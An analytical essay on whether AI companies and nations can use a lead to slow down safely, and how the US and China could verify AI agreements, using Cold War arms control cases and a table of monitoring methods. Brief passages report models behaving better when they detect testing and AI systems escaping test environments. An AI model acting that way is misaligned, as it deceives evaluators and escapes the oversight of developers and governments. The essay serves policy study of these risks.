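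A few companies have used a lead to work on safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public about a year later, when the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. OpenAI also had a large lead during its long tests of GPT-4. But it released ChatGPT in November 2022, during those tests, and set off the commercial race. Anthropic's delay gave it time for its own research but did not slow other companies.

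In the clearest recent case, Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities were too dangerous for general release, and gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. The makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with additional safeguards. If a competitor had been about to release an equally capable model, the two-month delay would have cost Anthropic more and protected fewer people.

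OpenAI's delays in 2026 show that a company can also slow down when it isn't ahead. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Later it had to pause training and cancelled a release, even though Karpf and others thought Anthropic was ahead. These decisions followed failures that the company could not ignore, much as NASA stopped crewed flights after the Apollo fire.

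A country's lead is also different from a company's lead. Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and four months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it spends two extra months on testing, it falls behind at home while the United States remains ahead of China. It can use the full four months only if the other American companies wait too. Widening the national lead by another year would not help this company if its American competitor remained one month behind. The second step of Amodei's plan therefore matters a great deal, and an antitrust exemption could do more for safety than tightening the chip rules again.

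Trying to lead can also speed everyone up. Amodei admits in Part 2 that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes good safety practices attractive to others. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that by Amodei's own account a company can promote good practices without being first. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes hasn't.

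Hyams expects Chinese companies to slow down if American ones do. If they do, the United States could wait longer than its current lead suggests. *America First*, an openly speculative newsletter essay, makes a similar argument about foreign open-weight models. It also suggests that companies could delay public releases while continuing their internal work. That would protect the lead, but the research that Amodei considers most dangerous would continue.

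Slowing down may also weaken America's position less than its lead in months implies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would change the race by only about 1 or 2%. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. A leading American company has around 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American company's research would go about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese company's if their models were equally capable.

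On these figures, the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could even let its lead shrink and rebuild it later. Better security would also protect the lead from spies. Parrack adds that accidents and cancelled releases have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might not slow it down overall.

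The calculation depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not combining its companies' computing power in one project. It also compares one American company with one Chinese company. An American company that moved two-thirds of its computing power away from research would probably stay level with China, but it would soon fall behind any American competitor that had not done the same.

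## Can rival powers check each other's restraint?

The kind of freeze on AI development that Amodei describes would require the United States and China to check each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. They limited things they could watch from a distance, and later a few things that inspectors could check without learning much else. By that standard, the United States and China could already check some limits on large data centres. They have no reliable way to check how the other trains or uses its models, and their 2026 agreements don't commit them to any checking.

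### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, often called the red telephone. The hotline needed no verification because neither side had promised to give anything up.

A ban on nuclear tests needed checking. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, and when negotiations began in 1958, scientists often could not tell the two apart. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The Americans therefore wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

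The United States first asked for about 20 inspection visits a year, and by early 1963 had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He thought an American negotiator had already accepted that number, and felt tricked when Washington asked for more. The two sides also disagreed about how visits would work, including how large an area a team could search.

The number of inspections mattered, though less than the quarrel over it suggests. If 70 tremors a year remained unexplained, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 37% chance. Kennedy also needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven inspections were too few, while Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies.

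In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban all others. Each side could check this ban from outside the other's territory. Winds carry radioactive debris across borders, which is how an American aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. Sound from an underwater explosion travels thousands of kilometres, and satellites can pick up the radiation from one in space. The ban stopped most of the fallout, but about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after it, underground.

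### Tools that the arms race paid for

The failure to agree on inspections led ARPA to fund research on detecting nuclear explosions from 1959. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found that American funding for seismology rose about thirtyfold in two years. The government also supplied standard seismometers to some 120 stations around the world. Their records helped confirm in the late 1960s that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, so civilian science also benefited. Countries with earthquakes would have improved their instruments anyway, but probably not on that scale or so soon.

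By 2006 seismometers could detect a North Korean nuclear test of less than one kiloton. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it still isn't in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Being able to detect small tests removed one objection to the treaty, but it didn't make governments want it.

Satellites had a more immediate effect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. Negotiations for a freeze failed in 1964, while similar talks led to the SALT I agreements of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without its help. The agreements also banned interference with these satellites.

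Intelligence agencies had wanted the satellites to find targets and count Soviet weapons, so the equipment that made restraint possible was funded because of the rivalry. But the limits covered only what a camera could see. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, and nobody could count those warheads from orbit.

### What inspections added in 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, which could move at night and hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realised it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors could have entered sensitive American factories.

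The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. As Coe and Vaynman describe, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

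Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of this kind. American intelligence had found the Russian missile without inspectors, but this did not persuade Russia to give it up.

### A ban without inspections

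The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

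Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons program. The equipment for growing dangerous bacteria is much like the equipment for making vaccines, and Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a stricter treaty. In 2001, when other countries had nearly finished negotiating an inspection system, the United States rejected it. American officials said the system would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

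### Why inspections are so hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state can arm and another monitors it. In a "closed" deal, the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. In an "open" deal, the other state also lets inspectors in.

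A simplified example shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose a state that secretly tries to build a weapon has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. Trying costs 1 and success is worth 40, so the state's expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. An arms race would cost the two states 5 in total, so a deal that avoids it gives them 5 to share.

A side that cheats loses its share if it succeeds, since everyone can then see the weapon, or if the other side catches it before then. Even if its share is the whole 5, a 10% chance of success and spying that catches 30% of unfinished attempts give it an expected loss of 5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 1.85, which is less than the temptation to cheat. If inspections raise the detection rate to 80%, the expected loss rises to 4.1, which is more than the temptation.

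But the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. Doing so is worth 3 more to it than having no deal, so it must receive at least 3 of the 5, which leaves at most 2 for the inspecting state. If the inspectors learn secrets that would be worth more than 2 in a conflict, the inspecting state gains more by using those secrets than by keeping the deal, and no division of the 5 satisfies both states.

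Coe and Vaynman test the argument on cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries:

- *Navies between the world wars.* The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.
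- *Iraq, 1990–2003.* Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, most often at palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.
- *The Cold War.* A CIA report of 1951 had already observed that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also disclose more American secrets.

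The Iraqi case is especially persuasive because Iraq had little left to hide except the things that protected its leader. The INF case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Soviet Union accepted inspections because it had come to believe they would embarrass its armed forces more than weaken them. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, also wanted better relations and lower military spending, and may have accepted inspections for those reasons. Three groups of cases also can't show how often the main obstacle was the trade-off rather than leaders' desire for more weapons.

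### Why AI is a harder case

According to a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, verification would mean independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether they tested it properly. An agreement between governments could also limit how many advanced chips each side has or how its armed forces use a model.

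The largest AI projects are harder to hide than biological weapons programs, which makes restraint easier to check. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American lawmakers have used, would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Those chips and their cooling would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Only a few companies can make such chips.

In some respects AI resembles the aircraft of the 1930s, which factories could quickly switch from civilian to military use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both features. The same chips can run a shopping assistant and plan air strikes on the same day.

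Limits on AI would also require states to give up more than limits on missiles would. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming is pure waste, so both sides save money by stopping. Slowing AI, however, would delay useful products. If those losses came to 2 in the example above, the states would have only 3 to share instead of 5. The deal would then work only if detection were perfect and inspectors learned no secrets. A greater fear of catastrophe would raise the amount to share again, as in the moratorium model.

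Spies also have less time to notice a new AI model than they had to notice a battleship, because a developer can train a model in a few months, while a battleship took years to build. Inspectors could also steal more from an AI developer than from a missile factory, because a copied model file is a finished product.

### How governments could check AI limits

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts these methods into three groups by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. The first needs almost none, the second needs permission to enter, and the third needs the state to accept rules about the hardware. The table covers the main proposals in this literature.

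| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and purchase records | Large data centres | Little that a rival can't already see | In use |
| Counting chips from factory to data centre | Missing or undeclared chips | Each side's total computing power | Feasible for new chips; records of older ones are poor |
| Location checks on chips | Chips outside their permitted region | Where the chips are | Optional software for some chips |
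| Visits to data centres | How many chips there are and how cables connect them | Security arrangements and other customers' work | Feasible once governments agree |
| Sensors on cables and power supplies | Many chips working on one large job | The size and timing of the work | Research |
| Re-running samples of a training run | False reports about that run | Code, data and the model, unless a sealed facility protects them | Small experiments |
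| Chips that record or limit their own work | Forbidden jobs on those chips | Depends on the design; could include a back door | Years away |
| Joint safety tests | Dangerous abilities in a given model | The model's abilities and the testers' methods | Common within countries, not between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Anything the staff know | Usable now, but weaker in closed states |

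Counting chips resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) accounting for uranium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with what AI would need. A major difference is that inspectors can swab traces of uranium from a wall years later, while a finished training run leaves almost none. Smuggling is another problem. CNAS has estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could be far lower or higher. That many H100s in one place could complete the training run described above in about three weeks.

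A location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. By late 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software for such checks.

Sensors on the cables between chips can distinguish training from ordinary use by measuring how much data passes, without reading it. Chips training one model exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering customers' questions can work in small groups. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

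For a more exact check, the developer could save copies of its model during training and hand over a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would pick stretches of the training at random, repeat them on computers both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer had lied about 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 random stretches would reveal it about 95% of the time. If the computers were sealed off and gave only a yes or no, the method would work much like the sensor at Votkinsk. The method would miss any training run the developer had not declared.

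*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Combining them helps because a cheating state would have to defeat them all. However, many of these tools have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They still find promising approaches, along with much that needs research.

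Limits on computing power also become less effective as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring strict oversight, including model and security audits, above a threshold of computing power. If developers halve the computing power they need each year, a model well above the threshold today will need only an eighth as much in three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would extend oversight to more data centres and so require more intrusive checks.

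Safety tests could mislead inspectors, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better than usual. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help with both problems, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its leading companies.

Military use is the hardest to check. An outsider can't tell from a missile strike whether an officer considered the target for an hour or approved a computer's choice in two seconds, and programmers can remove a required human approval with a software update.

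Scher (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, defines verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, so it doesn't have to be perfect. By that definition, the United States and China could already verify a promise to declare every data centre above a certain size, mainly by using satellites and power records. Such an agreement would therefore be almost ready to sign. A list of data centres would not make any model safer by itself, but later limits would require one.

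### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After the leaders' Beijing summit in May 2026, specialists writing for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether new channels for dialogue would help. The September summit in Washington produced two written commitments on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House published nearly the same text.

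The two texts differ on a small point. The White House says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses the term "AI".

A larger gap is that neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar gap from 1963 until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of events such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems. An AI agreement could list comparable events, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control and attacking computers in the other country.

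Reporting such an event also carries risks. In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that a company or country that discloses a failure may show attackers where it is weak. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off on a smaller scale. Zhang and Du argue that the two countries can still cooperate to stop AI-enabled cyber incidents from spreading, because both depend on shared software and supply chains. This cooperation requires no slowdown and little trust. But a communication channel works only if the other side answers, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

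The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups.

The November talks in Shenzhen produced less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a plan to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general. China's account also included a call to keep AI under human control, according to Thorbecke. Trump said the two sides had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

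The most specific commitment is the least well documented. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By contrast, both governments put in writing the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions, and nobody could verify it with current methods.

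### Has rivalry made agreement more or less likely?

Rivalry deserves little credit merely for getting the two countries to negotiate, because without it they would have less need for an agreement. In both 1963 and 2026, a shared danger did more to create the opportunity. The hotline and the partial test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within ten months. The incident channel followed several cases in which American AI systems escaped from test environments.

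Rivalry has helped by giving each side reasons to watch the other. American agencies already track Chinese chips and data centres to enforce export controls, and the same information could help verify an agreement. But the controls also weaken one of the most promising methods of verification. While China depends on foreign chips, inspectors can count much of its computing power at a few foreign factories. The controls push China to make its own chips, so more of its supply comes from factories that only China can inspect.

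Export controls have made location checks look hostile as well. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring them on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained back doors. China might have accepted location checks more readily in a deal that also covered American chips.

The latest American chip rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip dispute as unresolved. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, presents the new curbs as a test of relations.

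For now, a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools. In September Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science chief, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Xi gives up less by taking his position, because China is behind and a slower race would suit it, and Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Rivalry has therefore narrowed the likely agreement to talks and warnings, even though both governments accept that they share some of the dangers.

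Better verification tools would still matter if a serious accident changed the governments' minds. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that governments should pay to develop them now. The Cold War record supports this, since American research on detecting nuclear tests began four years before the partial test ban and long before anyone could check a full one. Each government could also start alone. Methods for watching data centres from outside would be useful to it even if talks failed, and methods for proving its own compliance would give it something to offer if talks resumed.
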